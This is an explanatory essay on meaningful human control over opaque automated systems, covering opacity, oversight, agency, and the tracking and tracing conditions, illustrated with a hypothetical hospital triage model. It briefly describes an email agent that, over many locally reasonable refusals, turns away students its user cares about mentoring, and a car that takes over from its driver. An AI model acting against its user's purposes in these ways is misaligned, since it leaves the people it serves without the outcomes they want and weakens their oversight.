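# Meaningful human control and the loss of agency when people delegate to opaque automated systems

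## What delegation, opacity and control mean

Meaningful human control is control over an automated system strong enough that people's reasons guide what the system does and someone can fairly be held responsible for the result. The phrase spread in the early 2010s through the debate about autonomous weapons, and it now comes up wherever people hand decisions to machines. The issue has become pressing because people delegate more decisions than they used to, and many of the systems work in ways that nobody, including their makers, can follow. Writers on the subject often treat three separate questions as one: whether such systems can still reflect human values, whether anyone controls them, and what people lose by relying on them.

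Delegation means handing a task or decision to another person or system, with some authority to carry it out. That authority distinguishes delegation from using a tool. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, also distinguishes it from splitting a job into parts, because delegation assigns responsibility and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The paper classifies tasks partly by how much effort it takes to check the result and whether anyone can undo its effects. A formal mathematical proof is easier to delegate than a financial trade, because a computer can check the proof with little effort, while nobody can reverse the trade.

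As of December 2026, delegating to machines is ordinary. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit among the areas where automated systems make consequential decisions. Tomašev and colleagues describe AI agents that split a complex job and pass the parts to other agents.

A hypothetical hospital's emergency department uses a model trained on past records to rank arriving patients by urgency. Staff call patients in the order shown on a screen, but a nurse may override any ranking she thinks is wrong. Some mistakes cannot be undone, and the results are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened if another patient had gone first.

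Delegating to people has its own risks. In what economists call the principal–agent problem, the person who takes on a task may have their own motives and may withhold what they know. But the hospital could ask a junior doctor why she sent one patient in ahead of another, and her answer would be about the patients, even if it might be poor or self-serving. It is much less clear what it would mean to ask a learned ranking model the same question.

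### Why a learned model is opaque

A system is opaque when its users or makers cannot follow how it gets from input to output. An ordinary program need not be opaque. Suppose the hospital had written its rules by hand, giving two points for low blood pressure and three for chest pain in anyone over fifty, with the highest total going first. Someone would have chosen each rule and could explain why, and a nurse with the rulebook and a pencil could work out the same order as the computer.

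A learned model comes about differently. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the usual procedure for neural networks, which are functions built from many simple connected units. People choose the data: *n* past cases, each pairing a description *x* of a patient with a label *y*, say how badly the patient did over the next day. They choose an architecture, meaning the number of units and the pattern of their connections. This fixes a whole family of functions f(x; w), one for every possible setting of the weights *w*, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit acts on the next. And they choose a loss function L, which scores how far a prediction lies from the label; a common one is the squared difference, (y − f(x; w))². Training then looks for weights that make the average loss small:

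R(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The search starts from initial weights, often random, and repeats a small correction, w ← w − η∇R(w). The gradient ∇R(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the correction moves the weights the opposite way, and η sets the size of the step. People accept the result if it predicts well on cases not used in training, and otherwise change the architecture or the settings and run the procedure again. Nobody picks the weights, and a single weight seldom corresponds to a rule that a doctor would recognise.

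*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training procedure, which is transparent enough that beginners write their own versions as coursework, from the trained network, which nobody can survey. Stein and Raidl think the opacity starts earlier, because knowing the procedure is different from understanding what happens when it runs. Researchers with full access to the learning process still struggle to explain, for example, why some networks fit noisy training data perfectly yet predict well. Stein and Raidl attribute this difficulty to features that training shares with complex natural systems. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each correction depends on the results of earlier ones, and training is sensitive to the particular data. Without these features the network would not learn the way it does, so some of the opacity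 may be irreducible. This seems uncertain, though, because physicists understand a good deal about gases without following the molecules, and a coarser theory of learning could explain training in a similar way.

### Opacity in practice and in principle

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy. A firm that sells a hospital a model for ranking patients, for example, may guard it as a trade secret. The second is lack of technical skill, since a nurse could have all the model's code and still not understand it. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning, which leaves even the firm's engineers unable to explain, in terms a person could use, why the model ranked one patient ahead of another. A court can order the firm to disclose its model, and training can give people technical skill, but neither does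 much to solve the problem of scale and complexity.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, follow Burrell in holding that opacity depends on the user as well as the system, and they separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it if they had more skill or time. For example, it may have too many weights to go through, or its makers may retrain it every few weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. A system is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways. However, the causes they give for opacity in principle differ in kind, and one of them, mathematics that nobody knows yet, may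 be temporary.

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gives a stricter definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a knower X at a given time if X does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if knowing them all is "impossible, given the nature of X". More education can remove ordinary opacity, but essential opacity remains unless X's nature changes.

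Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, whose programs people write line by line, so a system can be essentially opaque without learning. A simulation has too many steps, carried out too fast, for any human or group of humans to follow. Humphreys regards idealisations such as a person with unlimited time to check every step as a fantasy, and he argues more broadly that such methods push humans away from the centre of knowledge. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that he later described a further difficulty with neural networks, which he called "representationally" opaque because the features a network constructs may have no clear meaning for experts in the field. People cannot follow a simulation's run but did write its equations, whereas they may not understand even the terms of a learned model's calculation.

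Whether a process is opaque therefore depends largely on which of its elements are relevant, and Humphreys says that this varies with the process. No nurse or engineer will ever check every multiplication behind a ranking, but they may be able to find out whether it relies on patients' postcodes, which is a smaller task. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, depends on such smaller questions having useful answers. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro describes opacity as a matter of degree, with essential opacity as the floor below which a given knower cannot reduce it. A process that is essentially opaque to someone may therefore still become less opaque to them.

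Seeing inside a system may also matter less than talk of "black boxes" suggests. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, argue that people who want to open the box confuse how an algorithm works with what is at stake in it. Published code can be unreadable to the public. Ride-share drivers, meanwhile, have found ways to take advantage of Uber's surge pricing without seeing its algorithm. They understood the system well enough to pursue their own ends, which is close to a kind of control.

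### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want to get done. It defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and to reach them reliably. Most writing on AI instead treats loss of control as a failure to constrain a machine. In the paper, a goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. It must not be a foregone conclusion, as the sunrise is, and reaching it by luck, as when someone wins a fair lottery, does not count as control. The paper gives the example of a farmer who controls his fields and has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

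They also distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach that goal. In an emergency department, the entity might be the hospital, and the system would include the nurses, the beds and the model that ranks patients. Suppose the goal is that no patient gets dangerously worse in the waiting room without anyone noticing. A manager who can switch the model off at any moment has power over it, but switching it off doesn't help achieve the goal if the staff can no longer sort forty patients without it. Conversely, a hospital that cannot interpret any of the model's weights might compare its rankings with outcomes every week, notice when it gets worse and change supplier. That hospital would have a fair amount of control despite understanding little about how the model works.

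Chin and colleagues name four requirements for control. The entity must be able to set and revise its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, calls requisite variety. And the goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole. These requirements apply to people, organisations and, with complications, societies. Control therefore always belongs to a particular person or group at a particular level. The nurse may have lost control of the order of the queue while the hospital keeps control of the death rate.

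The definition leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so a hospital that quietly lowered its goals to match what the model delivers might seem to be in control. Chin and colleagues can reply that replacing a good goal with a worse one is a failure of goal-setting, but then somebody has to judge which goals are worse.

Meaningful human control requires more than reliable results. A hospital could meet its targets every month and still have nobody who can answer for a patient who died in the corridor. The best-known account, by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, therefore requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and that its outcomes be traceable to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

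### In the loop and on the loop

The usual proposal for keeping control is to have a person oversee the machine. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early report against autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons by that person's role. A weapon with a human *in the loop* fires only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on the loop* selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can override it. The terms mean much the same outside warfare, where a person in the loop must approve each action and a person on the loop watches and can intervene. The nurse is on the loop because the ranking stands unless she changes it. If the hospital made her press "approve" for every patient, she would be in the loop, but she would still have only the same information on her screen and the same few seconds to decide.

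Neither arrangement guarantees control. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively absent. It cited the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, whose operator has about half a second to override it. Wood and Rebera add that supervisors may also understand the system poorly or be unable to monitor every step. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

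Some supervisors have formal authority over an automated system but little real control. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a recommendation for fear of the consequences if it later proves correct. As an example of oversight without power, it cites the algorithm that Ofqual, the exams regulator, used to adjust British students' grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm worked. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for cases where people nominally decide but in practice follow the machine, and it advises organisations to treat such systems as if they were fully automated. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes a similar point about AI assistants, that a user who has the final say on whether to use an assistant's work does not thereby control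 its later effects.

Supervision can still work. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and lets him go. The guard could not have predicted the error, but he has independent evidence and the machine does nothing until he decides, two advantages the nurse may lack.

### Agency and the sense of agency

Agency is the capacity to form one's own goals and bring them about through one's own actions. It overlaps with control, but a hospital can be in control through the work of hundreds of people, while a person's agency depends on what that person does. People disagree about how far instructing a machine counts as one's own action, and the answer affects whether delegation looks like a gain or a loss of agency.

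The *sense* of agency is the experience of causing an outcome. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, stresses that the brain constructs this experience and can get it wrong. Many buttons at pedestrian crossings do nothing because timers run the lights, and most people who press them don't notice. In the 1960s a sociologist saw St. Louis cab drivers throw dice hard when they wanted high numbers and gently when they wanted low ones. An override button could mislead the nurse in the same way if having it reassures her but she never has the grounds to use it.

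The opposite error is also possible. Psychologists separate the *feeling* of agency, which needs no reflection, from the *judgement* of agency, which people make when they think about what happened. They often measure the feeling through time perception, because a voluntary action and its effect tend to seem closer together in time than they were. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants gave a computer an instruction and it acted. Participants showed a feeling of agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. They still judged that they had caused the outcome, provided it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. The tasks were simple and the time measure is indirect, so the results are weak evidence about a nurse's working life. But they show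 that a person can judge that she caused a result without having felt that she did, which makes the feeling a poor guide to who is in charge.

### Three questions about one hospital

Whose values guide the ranking depends heavily on choices people made before training. If the developers labelled past patients by whether doctors sent them to intensive care, the model learns to predict those doctors' decisions, including any prejudice in them. If they used deaths within two days, a patient in agony with a kidney stone ranks lower, because kidney stones rarely kill. Neither label is neutral, and because the trained model is opaque, it is harder to tell which values it picked up from the data beyond those its developers intended.

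*Who controls the ranking?* Even if the hospital chose the label carefully and everybody endorses it, the nurse may have no control over the ranking if patients arrive every ninety seconds and she sees only a number. The hospital may have control if somebody there compares the rankings with patients' outcomes and can act on the results. Nobody may have control if the supplier updates the model, the hospital trusts the supplier, and the nurse trusts the hospital.

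The nurse might lose a good deal by relying on the model to rank patients, even if its values are sound and the hospital is firmly in control. An experienced nurse learned to notice grey skin, or a child who is too quiet, by ranking patients herself and finding out when she was wrong. If she stops ranking, she may stop noticing these signs, and a new colleague may never learn to. When a mother asks why her son has to wait, the nurse can only point to the model's ranking. But she may gain time to sit with frightened patients, and the model may catch a case she would have missed. Scrapping it would give her back the practice but would not necessarily make the queue fairer. At the end of a twelve-hour shift, she too ranks partly by habit and prejudice, and she could not always explain how.

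## The view that control means a system answers to human reasons

Suppose the hospital's model puts a man with a torn aorta near the bottom of the queue and he dies waiting. With an ordinary machine, people hold the manufacturer responsible if it was faulty and the operator responsible if she misused it. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine this practice. He held that people can fairly answer for a machine's behaviour only if they were able to predict it. The makers and operators of a learning machine are in principle unable to do so, because its behaviour depends on what it learns as well as on written rules. Nobody can then fairly answer for the harm, and he called this a responsibility gap. He thought society must either accept the gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's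 *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his claim as one of degree: the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. He held that a just war requires somebody who can justly answer for each death. He argued that neither the programmers nor the commanding officer can do so for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, because they do not control which targets it selects. Nor can the machine itself, because it cannot suffer and so punishing it makes no sense. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Both arguments depend on the claim that people lack control over the machine, which raises the question of what kind of control would be enough.

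### How the phrase entered the weapons debate

Article 36, a British group that campaigns to limit the harm weapons do, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to British policy. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence document had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as potentially legal. The promise and the document were compatible if "human control" meant as little as setting a few parameters, which someone does for even the most autonomous weapon.

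Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control over each attack. The operator and planners would need enough information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a target and the likely effects. A human would have to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later told members of Parliament that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

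The phrase soon entered treaty talks, often without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, warned that people were starting to use it differently. Some meant control over a weapon system as a whole, some over its critical functions and some over each attack.

### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define "meaningful human control" precisely. They start from the philosophy of free will, which asks how much control a person needs over an act to be responsible for it. They side with compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if earlier causes explain what they do. If responsibility required a special human power to escape causes, handing a decision to a machine might immediately end anyone's responsibility for it.

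The particular theory they use comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a responsible person has *guidance control* over what she does. This requires two things of the mechanism, or process, that leads to her action:

1. The mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. In a wide enough range of situations, it would recognise strong reasons for acting differently and lead her to act on them.
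2. The mechanism is her own. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for the effects, and she has good evidence for these beliefs.

An agoraphobic who sees an injured stranger through his window may know he ought to help, but his phobia keeps him indoors, so he fails the first condition. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin treats the method as her own, because she knows she chose to rely on chance and cannot blame the coin.

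Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating the people, machines and procedures that produce a decision as a single mechanism. In the hospital, the mechanism includes the model, the screen, the nurse and the managers who decide how to use them. The mechanism as a whole has to respond to reasons, even if some of its parts don't. A crude model might be good enough if nurses check every waiting patient every ten minutes, while a much better model might not be good enough if nobody checks on the patients.

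### Tracking

The first condition of their account, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts. "Respond" does not imply that the system understands anything. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person S knows a true proposition P only if her belief would have varied with the facts:

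- if P were false, S would not believe P;
- if P were true, S would believe P.

A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently, and in the right way, had the reason been different. A thermometer tracks temperature in the same way, because the mercury would have stood lower had the room been colder. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls the two parts of this condition world-tracking, which covers the facts, and reason-tracking, which covers the values, purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible.

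A system does not meet the condition if it gets good results for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an image classifier that did well at telling wolves from huskies in photographs, but relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

One version of the hospital's system passes this test. Nurses enter new measurements every fifteen minutes, and a patient whose blood pressure falls moves up the queue. When the doctors decide that severe pain should count for more, the supplier adjusts the model and patients with kidney stones move up too.

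In a version that fails, the model has learned that people who arrive by ambulance tend to be seriously ill, and it relies heavily on this. Its average accuracy is good, but it fails at world-tracking because it ranks the man with the torn aorta too low when he comes in his wife's car and would have ranked him near the top had he come by ambulance. A model that followed symptoms perfectly but kept ignoring pain after the doctors changed their policy would fail at reason-tracking.

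A hospital could also repair tracking without changing the model, by sending every child straight to a nurse and using the model only for adults. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that separate lanes could keep a self-driving car under control even if it could not deal safely with cyclists.

### Tracing

Philosophers use the idea of tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even if he was too drunk to control the car. His responsibility goes back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person's earlier choices to everybody who designs or uses a system. At least one of these people must understand, or be in a position to understand, both of the following:

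- what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects, given their role.

Meaningful human control requires the same person to understand a system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for how it is used. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends misuse, but there is still a responsibility gap.

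The hospital would fail in the same way if the supplier's engineers knew that the model was unreliable for patients over eighty but thought this was the hospital's problem, while the medical director took full responsibility for a model she believed worked for everyone. It would pass if the director had studied the model's errors and knew about the older patients and that she would have to answer for them. She would then have a reason to act before anyone died, which is much of the point of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is not only a way to find someone to blame afterwards.

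A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. On this view, a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it in an unlawful attack anyway, still has meaningful human control over it, because the weapon responds to her reasons and she understands what she is doing. By the same logic, a hospital that deliberately put wealthy patients first would control its queue.

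As worded, the conditions also require two kinds of understanding but not the power to act on them. A safety officer might understand exactly how the model fails, and know that the public will blame her, without having any authority to change the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven presumably want to exclude this case, since they say that tracing requires people who can take active steps to prevent harm.

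### Near and distant reasons

Engineers can do little with an instruction to track "the relevant reasons" unless it specifies them. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a scale of reasons for partly automated cars, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents. *Proximal* reasons are close in time to an action and narrow in content, such as the intention to brake now. *Distal* reasons are broader and further removed from the action, such as the plan to get home safely, or a value or social norm. Different people tend to hold reasons at different points on the scale. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) places drivers towards the proximal end and society, with its values and norms, at the distal end.

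A car may track a driver's near reasons but not his broader plans. In 2016 a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise, killing the driver. The car would have braked had he pressed the pedal, so it tracked his near reasons. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car failed to track that plan when it missed the lorry. It also failed to slow to a stop when he did not respond to warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control, if it makes the car better at carrying out people's broader plans.

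Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the scale with a simple rule: a car follows the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In one of their stories, a tired man tries to drive past the scene of an accident. The controls stop working, the car pulls over and a recorded voice orders him to get out and help, as the law requires. Society has more control over this car than over an ordinary one, and the man has less. The scale sorts the reasons but doesn't determine whose reasons should take priority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on their rule, and they say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

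Distant reasons matter even more when a system takes many small steps. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. The agent has a good local reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full slot or a minor topic. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice, and she cares a great deal about mentoring. Checking any single refusal would have revealed nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues propose that she write down her purposes, limits and values beforehand, along with the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. They accept that this document will never be complete, and propose that she revise it when she sees what the agent has done.

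### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned tracking and tracing into four properties that a design team can look for:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", meaning the situations in which it can and morally ought to operate, and the AI stays inside it.
2. The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the system and its context, including each other's abilities and limits.
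3. The relevant people and AI have the ability and authority to control the system, so that the people can act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property supplies the power that the wording of tracing left out. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow an ordering from research on human–machine systems:

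responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have authority over, and should have authority only over what they are able to do. A safety officer who cannot change the model is responsible for more than they have authority over. If a nurse has an override button but only a few seconds to use it, they have the authority to intervene without the full ability to do so.

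One of their examples is a firm that uses software to score job applicants' video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The firm trained the software on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. Neither the applicants nor the employer can find out how it arrives at a score. If the employer, the applicants and the software use different notions of "creativity", the second property is missing. A manager who signs off on the resulting shortlist without assessing anyone lacks the third.

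Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for meaningful human control, but they don't think the four together guarantee it. Each property also comes in degrees, and they leave how much is enough to be settled by close study of each case.

Researchers have started to measure some of this. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of 24 drivers in a car that steered itself past slower traffic. In each of eight automated trials, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. In half of the trials the driver and the car turned the wheel together, and in the other half the driver took over completely by pushing hard enough. After each trial, the drivers rated several statements, including one that the car had understood their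 intentions. The more the driver's force on the wheel conflicted with the car's, the less understood the drivers felt.

The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and from one university, and George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method. The ratings also measure whether drivers felt in control, which may differ from whether they were. If an inattentive driver let the car move towards the motorcyclist, there would be no conflict at the wheel.

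### Does control require seeing inside the system?

As originally defined, neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to see inside a system. Tracking concerns what the system would do in other circumstances, and people can learn a lot about that by testing it on different cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow for machine learning, provided the system responds reliably enough for its purpose. Tracing requires someone to understand what the system can do and what its effects may be, but not its mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades knowing a fair amount about its effects on patients but not how it worked.

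However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. A system that happens to track the right reasons is not under meaningful human control unless somebody can show that it does. Suppose the model uses thirty yes-or-no facts about each patient. The hospital could test whether one of them matters, such as arrival by ambulance, by changing only that fact in real records and comparing the rankings. For a single patient, changing each fact in turn takes thirty tests. But facts can matter in combination, and thirty of them allow 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. Testing one is easy once somebody suspects it matters, but the hospital can try only a tiny fraction of them, so a lot depends on whether somebody thinks of the right ones.

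Looking inside the model might suggest what to test, but it isn't part of the definition. The definition also doesn't say how strong the demonstration must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention only setting a reasonable threshold for the purpose at hand.

Some later versions of tracing are stricter. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want "explicit, explainable and inspectable" links between a system's actions and the human decisions behind them, which they acknowledge demands more than the original condition. The hospital can record who chose the training label and who approved the supplier, but it will struggle to show how the choice of label led to one man's place in the queue, because that choice affects the ranking through the model's weights. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, which adapts both conditions to scientific instruments, likewise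 holds that tracing fails if one cannot understand how the behaviour unfolds, although it lets each discipline decide what counts as understanding. Few large learned models would meet a standard that required a step-by-step account.

The original condition seems closer to what responsibility requires. A director who knows that the model underrates people who arrive by car can correct for it or stop using the model, whether or not she understands the weights. But a smaller version of Matthias's problem remains, because someone has to be able to understand the possible effects, and some failures of a learned model surprise everyone. The director may know roughly how often the model fails and still be unable to predict what the next failure will be.

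### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the reasons must be human. They can belong to designers, lawmakers or policy-makers as well as to the person operating the system. Which reasons are relevant is a moral question. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the hospital and still disagree about whether its queue is under meaningful human control, because one thinks pain should count and the other doesn't.

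The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, whose objections Baum and colleagues take up, found that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is a consideration that someone acts on, while a *normative* reason is one that actually counts in favour of the action. A manager may want ambulance patients to go first because he believes they are always sicker. If they are not, he has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. An addict acts on motivating reasons, his cravings, but lacks control because he cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

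This makes the unlawful attack hard to classify. If tracking concerns normative reasons, a weapon that carries out a commander's criminal wishes does not track the relevant reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven should not have counted it as under meaningful human control. The commander would then be responsible for an attack outside such control, which sounds odd but may be right, because she still knew what the weapon would do and that she would have to answer for it.

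Veluwenkamp also sees a problem with using tracking to determine who is responsible. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, whatever is a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If treating the sickest first does the most good, then the nurse, the manager and the supplier all have the same reason to want it, so knowing that the model tracks this reason doesn't show which of them is in control. Veluwenkamp considers three responses for defenders of the account, who could deny that moral reasons are shared in this way, return to motivating reasons, or use tracing alone to assign responsibility. He prefers the third.

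Baum and colleagues instead tie reasons to roles. The manager has a duty to these patients because of her post, even if a general moral principle underlies that duty. Baum and colleagues accept that their account covers only cases where somebody occupies a clear role. Veluwenkamp's solution applies more widely, but it limits what tracking can establish. A machine that always acted on the best moral reasons would satisfy the tracking condition even if no human could influence it. Only tracing and people's authority over the machine could then make the control *human*.

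### One phrase with several meanings

Scott Robbins doubts that people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" mean the same thing by it. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that he examines the words "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately to show how many things the phrase covers, and that no definition is generally accepted. Calvert also finds that attempts to put the idea into practice have been diverging.

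The differences have practical consequences. Article 36 wants a person to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a commander who plans an operation well could in principle control a weapon that later selects its own targets, though they doubt commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. Liu and Xu describe the main principle as humans having the final say over lethal choices. A nurse who must approve every ranking takes a positive action each time and formally has the final say, but the arrangement could still fail both the tracking and tracing conditions.

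Defenders can reply that the idea of a fair trial is useful even though people disagree about what makes a trial fair. That is a good answer for a general ideal, but it is less convincing for a law or a contract, since a supplier could choose whichever meaning is cheapest to satisfy. On weapons, UNIDIR advised people to say what they want control over. A hospital buying a model would do well to say both that and whose control it means.

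### Is there a gap, and is it always bad?

Daniel Tigard argued in 2020 that there is no responsibility gap to close. If he is right, the account loses much of its purpose. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies, not as a fixed test that everyone fails when machines learn. People are already held responsible for harms they could not predict in detail. A dog's owner, for example, has to answer for a bite even though she cannot foresee each one. Similarly, the hospital chose to use a model that it knew would sometimes be wrong, so it can owe the dead man's family an explanation and compensation even though nobody foresaw this particular error.

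Tigard's argument is persuasive about compensation, but responsibility involves more than that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, which concern blame, explaining oneself to the people affected, officials' accountability to the public, and people's readiness to prevent harm. The hospital could pay the family in full even if nobody could explain the ranking or thought it was their job to fix it. Insisting that somebody must always be responsible can also lead people to blame whoever was most closely involved, even if she could not have prevented the harm.

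Baum and colleagues distinguish answering for an outcome from being at fault for it. In their view, a person who deploys an AI agent must answer to others for what it does even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. They prefer the term "control gap", which people close by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable rather than by finding someone to blame.

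John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argued in 2022 that some of them are welcome. Some choices are tragic. If two patients need the last free bed, the nurse may wrong one of them whatever she decides. People deal with such choices by living with the guilt, passing the decision to somebody else or persuading themselves that it was not tragic. Danaher thinks passing the decision to a machine does less harm than passing it to a person, but only if people then accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

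One reply is that people still make the choice. Somebody decided to install the model and somebody chose its label, much as a person who tosses a coin has chosen to rely on chance. Danaher could answer that settling on a rule in a meeting is easier than choosing between two people in front of you, and this seems true. His argument is a good reason to spare the nurse guilt over a decision that had no right answer. It helps little in the case of the man with the torn aorta, because his low ranking was a mistake, and his family would want to know whether anyone was in a position to notice it.

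## The view that people can build values into systems they cannot inspect

The hospital could try to design its ranking model to be safe and fair before any patient arrives. Codes of ethics for AI often include this as a recommendation to developers. The recommendation makes sense only if machines can embody values, which some philosophers deny, and people can build those values into a machine whose workings they cannot follow.

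### Winner's bridges

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986, first published in 1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argues that people sometimes settle questions of power by the way they build things. His most famous example is some two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York for decades, supposedly built them low to keep out twelve-foot buses. Well-off white families could then drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, while poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly had no cars, could not easily get there. Winner thought the bridges would go on excluding people long after Moses died.

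The story may not be true. Winner took it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced Caro's account to two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with a planner who noticed the low bridges decades after their construction. Joerges pointed out that American parkways almost always barred buses and lorries, that higher bridges would have cost a lot more, and that other routes led to the beaches. The historian Kenneth Jackson also rejects the story. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, he relies on the landscape architect who oversaw the bridges' design and attributed their height to cost.

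Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, also had doubts until he measured the bridges, comparing 20 on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Clearances on the Southern State averaged 2.73 metres, against 3.08 and 3.13 metres on two other roads, according to figures Braverman (2017) quotes in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had told the truth.

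His measurements make it more likely that Moses wanted to keep buses out, but they don't show that the low bridges did so. A bus twelve feet (about 3.66 metres) tall is higher than the average clearance on any of the three roads, but the rules would have kept it off them anyway, so the bridges may have made little difference.

Winner's better example is Cyrus McCormick II, whose Chicago factory made reaping machines. In the 1880s McCormick spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines, which produced worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. But unskilled workers could run them, so he could get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

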